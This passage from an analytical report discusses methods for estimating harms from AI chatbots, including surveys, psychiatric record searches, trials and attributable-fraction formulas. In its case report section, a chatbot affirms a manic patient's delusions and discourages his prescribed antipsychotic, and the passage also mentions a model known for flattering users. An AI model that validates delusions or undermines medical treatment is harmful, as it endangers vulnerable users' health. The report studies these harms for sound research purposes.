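| Encountering online harms that may have been AI-generated, at least a few times | UK adults, late 2024 | 67% |
| Receiving health advice from AI that they believed was unsafe | US adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, late 2025 | 11% |
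| Harm caused by following ChatGPT's guidance | US users | 10% |
| Self-harm or suicidal thoughts triggered by chatbot use | UK adults who had used chatbots for mental health, late 2025 | 9% |

The 67% comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of 3,513 people drawn from a random panel, with a response rate of 62%. The sample is better than most, but the figure reflects exposure more than harm events, because respondents were asked about encounters with false information, fraud or scams, deepfakes, and content promoting violence, abuse or hate. Someone who deleted a fraudulent email counts the same as someone who lost their savings. For each type of harm, at least 20% of respondents were unsure whether AI had generated what they saw.

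The 11% in the second row, from the Gallup survey, is closer to the undesired responses in the last section, except that users, not clinicians, judged the advice. Users may have ignored the advice or misjudged it, and those who followed unsafe advice without realising it would have answered no. The 10% in the third row comes from a survey cited in *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), in which 70% of users found ChatGPT helpful. This question is about actual harm, but "harm" could mean a failed recipe or a lost job, so the answer can't be given a severity weight.

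The last row, from the Mental Health UK poll, is the most alarming. About 740 of the 2,000 respondents (37%) were users, and about 67 of those (9%) reported that chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Applied to the roughly 56 million people aged 16 or over in the UK, these shares imply that about 1.9 million people had been affected in this way. Asked whether chatbots had triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions, 11% of users said yes, which implies about 2.3 million people.

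Those totals are hard to believe. As with classifiers, mistaken answers can outnumber true ones when an outcome is rare. If 1% of users had these psychotic symptoms and 10% of the others ticked the box carelessly or meant something milder, 10.9% of users in the poll would appear to have them. The charity also describes its sample as nationally representative without explaining how the polling company recruited it.

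The question also asked people to judge cause. Someone whose suicidal thoughts got worse during a month of heavy chatbot use may blame the chatbot, although the thoughts may have led to the heavy use. Respondents may also misjudge the benefits, which they reported more often. Two thirds found chatbots beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a potential mental health crisis. Subtracting 9% from 20% would not give a net benefit, because both figures depend on what people think would have happened without the chatbot.

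A more concrete question avoids some of these problems. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider in the past 30 days. People can remember whether they skipped a visit in the past month, although skipping harms only those who needed the visit. Raynes and Maese project the 14% to 14 million US adults, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A quarter of the roughly 270 million US adults, or about 67 million people, have ever used AI for health, and 14% of 67 million is about 9 million. A total of 14 million would require about 100 million recent users. Perhaps the survey identified recent users with a broader question, but an analyst would have to find out before using either number.

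Some surveys collect reports from people other than those at risk. In a survey by BACP, a British association for counsellors and psychotherapists, 19% of therapists reported children receiving harmful mental health advice from AI. This share can't be converted into a number of children, because one therapist may have seen one such child and another ten.

#### Who does not answer

Surveys miss deaths, and people in hospital or in a severe crisis are unlikely to respond. Other people who have been harmed don't think anything is wrong. In Anthropic's data, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs continued to hold them, and a person who thinks a chatbot has revealed a conspiracy will not report a delusion. Self-reports can thus be too high for common complaints and too low for the most severe harms.

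Asking relatives helps with some of this. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports from people who had experienced delusions or other harms, or who knew somebody who had. But people chose to submit the reports, and those reporting second-hand were asked what type of harm the AI had caused, which assumes that it caused some. The reports help show what such cases look like. Dividing 185 by the number of chatbot users would not give a harm rate, because nobody knows how many people with similar experiences never heard of the study.

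The reports were hard to classify. The researchers who coded them agreed completely on which ones involved a death by suicide. They agreed in 93.5% of cases on harm to others, but their agreement corrected for chance was only 0.27 because most reports plainly involved no such harm.

### What fraud victims show about reporting

A good victim survey can also show how much harm never reaches an official source. Researchers ask a random sample of people whether a specific event happened to them, and ask those who say yes whom they told. The share of victims who complained to an agency is that agency's reporting probability for that harm.

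*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used surveys that the US Federal Trade Commission sponsored in 2005, 2011 and 2017. Victims complained to someone other than family and friends in about 45% of cases, but seldom to an authority.

| Who received a complaint | Share of victims |
|---|---|
| Seller or manufacturer | 30% |
| Credit card company, bank or other payment service | about 12% |
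| Better Business Bureau (a private complaints body) | just over 2% |
| Any government body | under 3% |
| Better Business Bureau or any government body | 4.8% |

At a complaint rate of 4.8%, each complaint represents about 21 victims. Fewer than 1% of victims complained to a state or federal authority, so each complaint to those authorities represents more than 100 victims.

The average doesn't apply to every fraud. Around 20% of victims of debt-relief fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, compared with less than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. If these bodies received complaints from 100 victims of debt-relief fraud and 10 buyers of weight-loss products, reporting probabilities of 20% and 1% would imply 500 victims of debt-relief fraud and 1,000 of weight-loss fraud.

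Complaint rates for language models probably vary at least as much. Reports of AI-assisted scams also depend on victims realising that AI was involved. If 4.8% of victims complain and half of those recognise the AI, the reporting probability is 2.4%, and each report represents about 42 victims. With a reporting probability of 4.8%, the FBI's 22,000 complaints involving AI would correspond to about 460,000 victims, and with 1%, to 2.2 million. Neither total is an estimate, because Anderson's surveys predate ChatGPT and covered other frauds.

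Anderson found little if any change in complaint rates between the three surveys, which gives some support to inferring a trend in harm from a trend in complaints. But how likely people are to report harm can change quickly. INFORMS's *Research Reveals How and Why a Redesigned FTC Website Increased Consumer Reporting* reports that the FTC made its online complaint form easier to use in October 2020, which increased reporting by 28%.

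Victim surveys have errors of their own. Some people never discover that they were victims. Others forget minor losses, or remember an event from two years ago as happening in the past year. Parikh and colleagues warn that people also misjudge how much they use digital products, and suggest checking their answers against phone data. A survey on chatbots could reduce these errors by asking about specific events, such as losing money or stopping a treatment, within a short period before asking whether a chatbot was involved.

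### Searching psychiatric records

Health records do not rely on a survey respondent's memory, and they include people too ill to answer a questionnaire. But the relevant cases are hard to find. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to search the text of clinical notes.

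In a study published in 2026, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus University examined the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 1, 2022 and June 12, 2025. They searched the 10.7 million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 alternative spellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with potentially harmful chatbot use.

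Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidality or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Each of the other categories had fewer than five patients, and Danish privacy rules prevented the researchers from giving exact numbers. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

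In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) made a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked only for psychosis and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the notes | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
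| Patients in psychiatric or behavioural care | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Patients with relevant notes | 126 | 73 |
| Patients with potentially harmful use | 38 (0.070%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Harm included | Any psychiatric harm | Worsening psychosis |

The gap between the two percentages is mostly due to the last row. The 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.020% of all the Danish patients, not far from Vanderbilt's 0.013%. With so few cases, chance could explain the remaining difference.

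Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The comparison doesn't support either finding, because theirs is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. The Danish figure for all psychiatric harms, 0.070%, is even closer to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but that match is also a coincidence.

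#### Why the count is a minimum

Only 126 of the 53,974 Danish patients, or 0.23%, had a note that mentioned a chatbot. If just a fifth of the patients used one at some time in those years, there were about 10,800 users, and the notes mentioned chatbots for about one in 86. Clinicians presumably record harmful use more often than harmless use, so multiplying the 38 cases by 86 would probably give too high a total. But they probably still missed most of the harmful use.

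The search of Danish patient records could have missed cases in several ways. Nobody routinely asked the patients about chatbots, and they may not have volunteered the information. Some may have admitted to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned "Gemini" or "AI" but contained neither search term. Many people never reach a psychiatric service at all. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had used AI for mental health advice did not follow up with a mental health professional, although that figure comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

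The count is a minimum for potentially harmful use, not for actual harm. Østergaard and his colleagues stress that the notes can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Some patients might have had the same delusions about something else. At Vanderbilt, two raters initially agreed on the type of AI involvement 86% of the time, so a different pair might have reached a different number from the same notes.

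Trends in the records are also unreliable. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the number of relevant notes rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. He calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for flattering its users, but the timing could also reflect growing chatbot use and more clinicians having read about AI psychosis.

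A later summary of the study omits these limits. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) records the whole Danish study as one entry in its monitor. The AI-generated text describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening conditions. An analyst who counted entries would find one harm event, but one who took the summary literally might think there were 54,000.

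### Case reports and the research literature

Case reports contain much more detail than a search of clinical notes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a British emergency department with insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. They had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot over three months. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. Without the phone, the doctors might never have learned about the conversations. She also had a fever and a week of cold symptoms, so the doctors had to investigate physical causes.

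Other cases also have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. An analyst who attributed the whole case to the chatbot would overstate the harm.

Case reports can establish that something happens, and sometimes suggest how, but they can't show how often it happens. Doctors publish cases because they are new or instructive, so nobody knows how many similar patients went unreported or how many people used the same product without trouble. Trends in the number of reports can also mislead, because reports may rise when a condition is first named and fall once editors no longer consider it new, regardless of how many patients there are.

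Collecting the literature doesn't solve this problem. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, searched five databases, found 3,137 articles and included 119. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied and does not pool their results into an estimate. The articles fall into five groups:

- 36 on dependence on AI, including emotional attachment and problematic use
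- 32 conceptual articles about possible harms
- 29 on the risks of using chatbots for mental health support, including tests of their replies to written cases
- 15 on relying on chatbots for thinking and studying
- 7 on AI psychosis

These article counts reflect what researchers are interested in and what is easy to study, so dependence isn't necessarily five times as common as psychosis just because it has five times as many articles. Much of the work on dependence uses questionnaires and finds that problematic use correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, but the symptoms may have come first. Diel and colleagues also note that earlier reviews mostly covered chatbots in supervised treatment, whereas many of the severe reported harms involve people using general-purpose chatbots on their own.

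*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital, notes that even estimates of how many patients use chatbots are largely absent. Clinics could estimate what their records miss the way Anderson did for fraud complaints. A clinic could ask every new patient a standard set of questions and compare the answers with the ordinary notes on the same patients. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients described harmful use, and the notes mentioned it for one of those 20. The recording probability would be 5%, and the 38 Danish cases would correspond to about 760 if the same probability applied there. But with so few cases, the 95% interval for that probability runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so the actual number of cases could be anywhere from 4 to about 800 times the recorded number. Clinics would have to question tens of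 thousands of patients to narrow that range usefully.

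## How much of the harm the models caused

Even a perfect count of psychiatric patients with harmful chatbot use would not show how many would have become just as ill without a chatbot. To estimate the attributable fraction (the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure), researchers must estimate what would have happened to the same people without it. They can't observe this, so they use people who didn't use a chatbot, or who used a different one, as a stand-in.

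The harm a chatbot causes depends on what the person would have done without it. In a trial published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text with a supportive chatbot for two weeks, to text with a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a brief journal entry. Texting with the chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting with the fellow student. So a chatbot could leave someone worse off if it replaces a friend, even if it would do no harm to someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

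### From relative risk to a share of cases

The relative risk (RR) is the risk of an outcome among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. In 1953 the epidemiologist Morton Levin published a formula that turns it into a share of all cases in a population:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here p is the share of the population exposed. If we set the risk of unexposed people at 1, exposed people have a risk of RR, and the average over everyone is 1 + p(RR − 1). Without the exposure the average would be 1, so the excess is p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the actual average gives the fraction.

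Suppose that 20% of adults use chatbots for company and their RR of depression is 1.10. The fraction is 0.02 / 1.02, or 2.0% of all cases. With an RR of 0.95, it is −0.01 / 0.99, or −1.0%, which means chatbots prevented more cases than they caused. In a country with a million cases of depression, the first RR implies about 20,000 extra cases and the second about 10,000 fewer.

An error of 0.15 in the RR is easy to make. If 10% of unexposed people become depressed, a randomised trial needs nearly 15,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an RR of 1.10. The largest trial of general chatbot use described below had about 3,500 participants in total.

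### When users differ from non-users

Levin's formula assumes that, without a chatbot, users would have had the same risk as non-users, but distressed people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. Researchers usually adjust the RR for this, for example by comparing distressed users only with distressed non-users. But putting the adjusted RR into Levin's formula gives the wrong answer. An invented population of a million people shows why.

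| | Distressed people | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chatbot users | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Risk of depression without a chatbot | 20% | 2% | |
| Risk of depression with a chatbot | 22% | 2.2% | |
| Cases among users | 11,000 | 3,300 | 14,300 |
| Cases among non-users | 10,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Extra cases due to chatbots | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 |

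Chatbots actually caused 1,300 of the 39,300 cases, or 3.3%. An analyst who ignored distress would find a risk of 7.15% among users and 3.125% among non-users, for an RR of 2.29. Levin's formula would attribute 20.5% of cases to chatbots. With the correctly adjusted RR of 1.10, the formula gives 2.0%, which is too low because it treats the 20% of people who use chatbots as if they were at average risk, although they include half of the distressed people.

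Olli Miettinen published a version in 1974 that avoids this error by using the share of cases who were exposed:

attributable fraction = share of cases exposed × (RR − 1) / RR

In the example, users account for 14,300 of the 39,300 cases (36.4%), and 36.4% × 0.10 / 1.10 gives the correct 3.3%. Miettinen's version requires knowing which patients used a chatbot, and few clinics ask. It also doesn't correct an RR from a study that measured distress badly.

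### Extra cases and individual people

Among the users in this example, 1,300 of 14,300 cases, or one in 11, are extra. We can't tell from this fraction which patients the chatbot harmed, and it doesn't mean that each case has a one in 11 chance of being due to the chatbot. Sander Greenland and James Robins explained why in 1988.

If 20 of 100 distressed users would have become depressed without a chatbot and 22 did with one, the chatbot may have caused two cases and prevented none. It could also have caused seven and prevented five, or caused all 22 and prevented all 20. Each possibility gives the same risk ratio of 1.10, because a comparison between groups measures only the net effect.

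If a chatbot causes a relapse in March that would otherwise have happened in November, the person is ill for eight more months. A study that counts cases over a calendar year would still record one relapse, so the person would add nothing to the excess. The excess fraction is therefore at best a minimum for the share of cases in which a chatbot played a part, and a burden estimate would also need to include the eight extra months of illness.

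### Randomised trials

Random assignment protects best against reverse causation, in which distress leads to chatbot use, because the groups start out equally distressed on average. Later differences are therefore due to the assignment or to chance. But most of the trials compare one kind of chatbot use with another.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

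They also found that people assigned to a voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people assigned to text, after controlling for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the assignment affected how much time people spent. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day on text and 6.16 on the expressive voice, so comparing people who spent the same amount of time means comparing rather keen text users with ordinary voice users. A retitled version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

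People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjusting for how they started. But participants chose how long to use it, so the trial is no better than a survey at showing whether longer use caused these outcomes. A bad month, for example, may lead someone both to chat more and to feel lonelier by the end.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions with personalities ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version about either emotional topics or politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Emotional health was no different with warmer versions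 than with colder ones (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). This is good evidence against a large average effect of warmth over a month.

The topic made a small difference. People assigned to emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people assigned to politics (95% interval 0.01 to 0.11). Compared with a separate sample of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, people who talked about politics for a month improved and people who talked about emotions did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, although they had not randomly assigned people to the two samples.

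They also give a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed for one more to be affected. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For a warm version combined with emotional topics, the number was 11. Applying the one-in-23 rate to a billion users, which gives 43 million people, would be a poor way to estimate harm, because someone can fit this profile without having a disorder or any other loss. About 23% of all participants fitted it, and it depends on whether a person's ratings rose or fell over four weeks, which can also happen by chance.

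*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) comes closer to measuring the RR used in Levin's formula, because some participants received no chatbot. After three weeks, the 60 people assigned to ChatGPT scored 0.44 standard deviations lower than the 43 in the control group on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire. The two groups did not differ significantly on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being. Participants knew which group they were in, and this comparison was exploratory, so the benefit may be smaller or absent.

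Kuta excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. These precautions are necessary, but they make trials a poor guide to how an unsupervised chatbot affects the people most at risk.

### Surveys and cohorts

Large surveys include many people whom a trial would exclude, but they don't control who uses AI. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Of daily AI users, 32% had a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more out of 27, which indicates at least moderate depression, compared with about 26% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics, the odds of a score that high were 29% higher for daily users.

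Daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression, which corresponds to a risk ratio of about 1.20, because odds ratios exaggerate risk ratios when an outcome is this common. Daily users made up 12.5% of the people with at least moderate depression. If AI caused the whole difference, daily use would account for about 2.1% of that depression by Miettinen's formula, or 1.5 million US adults at the rates in the survey.

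Reverse causation could just as easily produce the result. Among people without that level of depression, 9.5% used AI daily. If depression led three in every hundred people to take up daily use, the unadjusted gap would appear even if AI had no effect on anybody's mood. Perlis and colleagues consider their data "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use. They found the association only for personal use, not for work or school. This could be because personal conversations with AI are harmful or because lonely or depressed people seek them out.

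The same team tried to separate the two directions in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). In a target trial emulation, researchers describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, then imitate it with existing data, weighting people so that the groups are similar at the start. The team compared people who used AI at least several times a week with everyone else, and measured depression with the PHQ-9 in a later survey. The frequent users scored 0.18 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher.

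The difference of roughly one point in the first survey lies outside this interval. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team's conclusion that the earlier findings "may have arisen from confounding". But the interval still leaves plenty of room for harm. If PHQ-9 scores followed a bell curve with the spread seen in the first survey, it would correspond to an RR of at least moderate depression between about 0.83 and 1.11. About 15% of participants were frequent users, so Levin's formula gives anything from minus 2.6% to plus 1.6% of cases. (Using his version here assumes that the weighting made the groups comparable.)

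The emulated trial also has weaknesses that could hide an effect. Only 3,109 of 19,099 participants returned for follow-up, and people who had become severely depressed may have been less likely to return. Many frequent users had presumably used AI for months before the study began, so their starting scores would already reflect any harm from that use. The data end in January 2025, too early to cover the models or habits of late 2026.

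#### Loneliness and companionship

Studies of chatbot companionship follow people who have more reason to be affected. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people used chatbots more for social purposes, they later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn describe these analyses as exploratory, and because the result depends on the measure used, it can't yet support an RR.

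*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented personas, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those using it heavily at follow-up had lower well-being. Spending less time with other people accounted for most of this link, which fits the theory that chatbots displace friends. However, use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. It was linked to well-being through chatbot use and social contact at follow-up, which the study measured in the same survey as well-being. Someone who had lost a partner or moved to a new city during the year might see fewer people, use the chatbot more and feel worse, which would produce the same pattern.

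*Beyond Frequency* (2026), a survey of Chinese students, found no association between how often they used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. Symptoms were slightly higher among students who used it for company or programming, and slightly lower among those who used it to look things up. The association with programming was a little stronger than the one with company. Since debugging code with AI seems unlikely to be worse for people than confiding in it, these small differences probably reflect which students choose each activity.

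### Deaths and admissions over time

Researchers can also track deaths or hospital admissions across a whole population and look for a change when exposure to chatbots changes. This doesn't require anyone to remember or report their chatbot use. No published time series appears to isolate the effect of chatbots on suicide or psychiatric admissions, and recent American figures show how hard that would be.

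AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study of a national crisis line that opened in July 2022. Based on earlier trends, 39,901 suicides were expected among people aged 15 to 34 in the period studied, but 35,529 occurred, 11% fewer. ChatGPT came out four months after the line opened, so an analyst who didn't know about the line could credit chatbots with preventing more than 4,000 deaths. If chatbots had caused 500 deaths in this group, those would be 1.4% of the total and easy to miss within an 11% drop. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* notes that the crisis line may not explain the whole drop either.

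Comparing states strengthened the crisis line study somewhat. Suicides fell by 18.2% in the states where answered calls rose most, and by 10.6% in those with low uptake. Researchers can make fewer comparisons of this kind for chatbots, because a company can release the same update everywhere on the same day. Parikh and colleagues suggest looking for natural experiments, such as a new law or a change to one platform's safety filters. If a country barred under-18s from companion chatbots, for example, researchers could compare psychiatric admissions of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after the ban. Reverse causation would be less of a problem, because a teenager's mood wouldn't affect when the ban began.

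### Why one relative risk may not be enough

A conventional RR assumes that the exposure is the same for everyone and that one person's exposure doesn't affect another's outcome. Epidemiologists call this the stable unit treatment value assumption. Parikh and colleagues argue that AI breaks both parts of it. As an example, they outline a study of 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression that would measure chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and phone logs. However good the data on use were, the chatbot would change between measurements, and each teenager would get replies tailored to them.

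The resulting RR would be an average over many versions of the exposure, weighted by how much people used each one. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that versions can differ in their effects. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and lower with a very warm one. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that warmth rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. An RR from a cohort that began in 2023 would therefore describe chatbots that were less warm than current ones. Researchers could partly solve this by recording the model version in each period and estimating a separate RR for each, but they would need many more participants.

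The effect on other people is harder to handle. If a student spends her evenings with a chatbot, her flatmate loses some company too, even if he never uses one. A study comparing the two would count him as unexposed, so his loneliness would raise the risk in the comparison group and push the RR towards 1, hiding harm to both. One remedy is to compare whole schools or friendship groups with different levels of use. Parikh and colleagues also recommend statistical methods that model the network between people and separate direct from indirect effects.

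### Judging a single case

When a patient has a suspected reaction to a drug, specialists often judge the case itself. The World Health Organization's system has four main categories, plus two for reports with too little information:

- Certain. The timing fits, no illness or other drug can explain the event, the patient improves in a plausible way after stopping the drug, and the event is a specific, recognised reaction. If necessary, it returns when the patient takes the drug again.
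- Probable. The timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improves after stopping the drug.
- Possible. The timing is reasonable, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
- Unlikely. The timing makes a connection improbable, and other explanations are plausible.

The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* gives enough detail to apply these categories. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. Over the following week he slept about five hours in six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He talked at length with ChatGPT, and his doctors later read a transcript. The chatbot affirmed his beliefs and played down the possibility of mania, even after he had gone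 to hospital. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, although it advised him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

The case involves at least three possible harms, and the answer isn't the same for all of them.

| Possible harm | Evidence for the chatbot's role | Other explanations | Suggested category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | He talked to it intensively that week | The conversation began after he took the drugs, which could cause mania without it | Unlikely |
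| Stronger or longer-lasting delusions | The transcript has many affirming replies, and he later felt the chatbot had made him worse | Drugs and lack of sleep | Possible |
| Refusing olanzapine at first | The chatbot advised against it, and he cited that advice | Poor insight due to mania; he refused the drug again weeks later | Possible |

His recovery does little to show how much ChatGPT contributed to his delusions. The hospital banned him from using it, but also treated him with olanzapine, sleeping pills and psychological support, and kept him away from drugs. Nobody could ethically expose him to the chatbot again to test whether the delusions would return.

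With chatbots, unlike drugs, anyone can send the same words to another model and compare the replies. The patient did this, and the other model suggested that he speak to a doctor or another health professional. This suggests that a better reply was feasible, but not that he would have followed it at the time.

An analyst can't turn these categories into an attributable fraction, because "possible" has no fixed probability. Of a hundred possible cases, five might not have happened without a chatbot, or sixty. It is more useful to distinguish between starting an illness and worsening it. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 cases of AI psychosis, and had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. If a chatbot prolongs an episode from six weeks to ten, an analyst should attribute the extra four weeks to it,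 plus any increase in severity. Counting all ten weeks would overstate the harm, and excluding the case because the person was already ill would understate it.

### Fraud and other misuse

For crimes, the attributable fraction is the share of damage that would not have occurred without the model. It includes all the damage from crimes that would not have happened and the extra damage from those that would have happened anyway. Suppose criminals used a language model in 100 frauds, each of which cost the victim $10,000. Without the model, 60 would have gone ahead with the same loss, 20 would have cost the victim only $4,000 each, and 20 would never have happened. The model accounts for 20% of the frauds, but for $320,000 of the $1 million lost, or 32%.

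The $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025 must also be multiplied by an attributable fraction. AI would account for $89 million of the losses if that fraction were 10%, and $714 million if it were 80%. The published total gives no basis for choosing between these fractions.

To help estimate what fraction of frauds a model caused, researchers can send test scam emails, some written by the model and some by a person, to people who have agreed to take part. But this experiment measures only how often an attempt succeeds, and a model can also help criminals make more attempts. If the model raises the number of attempts by 50% and the success rate by 20%, the number of frauds rises by 80% (1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8), and the model caused 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%, of them. An analyst who had only the success rate would calculate 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%.

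The fraction of harm attributed to language models also depends on which models are missing from the imagined world. A fraudster blocked by one company may switch to a competitor's model, or to an open model that runs on his own computer. The fraction attributable to each company's model could then be close to zero, even if the fraction attributable to language models as a whole was large. An estimate of total harm should compare the actual world with one that has no language models. A regulator deciding whether to restrict one product would also need to know whether its users would switch to another.

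### Harm prevented

Trials of chatbots designed for mental health give the clearest evidence of benefit. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) gave a random half of 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress free access to Mindsurf, an app with a chatbot trained on cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations and reduced severe symptoms by up to 27%. It also made women 35% more likely to have seen a psychotherapist in the previous month, so the app does not seem to have replaced human care. Therabot, another chatbot built for treatment, reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety more than a waiting list did, according to The Mental Elf.

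These benefits don't necessarily carry over to ordinary chatbots. Mindsurf limits its chatbot to mental health topics, has professionals review some conversations and uses a separate system to look for acute distress. Women used it for only about four hours over the six months, which is very different from talking to a companion every night. Kuta's small trial is the only one here that found a benefit from ChatGPT compared with no chatbot, and only on one of four measures.

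There is a good case for subtracting the harm that models prevented from the harm they caused, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend. Someone deciding whether people would be better off without chatbots needs to know the net effect. Counting only the harm caused would make almost any widely used product look bad, just as hospitals would look terrible if we counted only the patients they harmed.

One reason to report gross harm separately is that a net figure can hide avoidable harm. Suppose that 100,000 users would have become depressed without chatbots, and that chatbots cause 3,000 cases and prevent 8,000. The result is 95,000 cases, an RR of 0.95 and a negative attributable fraction. Yet 3,000 people are ill because of a chatbot, and better safeguards might spare many of them without reducing the benefit to the other 8,000. The people helped and the people harmed may also use different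 products, and the benefits of a supervised therapy app don't show whether a companion chatbot is safe enough.

It seems best to report the harm caused and the harm prevented separately, for the same product and population wherever possible. This is difficult because the methods measure different quantities. Case reports and incident databases give a rough, incomplete view of gross harm, while trials and cohorts estimate a net effect, since their averages already include everyone the chatbot helped. An analyst who calculates an attributable fraction from a trial and then subtracts the cases prevented would count the benefits twice.

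## Weighing mild harms against severe ones

Even if analysts knew how many cases of each harm chatbots had caused, they would still need a way to compare deaths, psychotic episodes, weeks of anxiety, and money lost to fraud. To add these up, they would have to decide, for example, how many weeks of anxiety are as bad as one death. Health researchers have made such decisions explicitly since the 1990s in the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm from hundreds of diseases and injuries worldwide.

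Their unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

For each death, the researchers count the years that a person of that age could still have expected to live, using the same reference table for everyone. For illness, they use a disability weight between 0 and 1:

years lived with disability = cases × disability weight × duration

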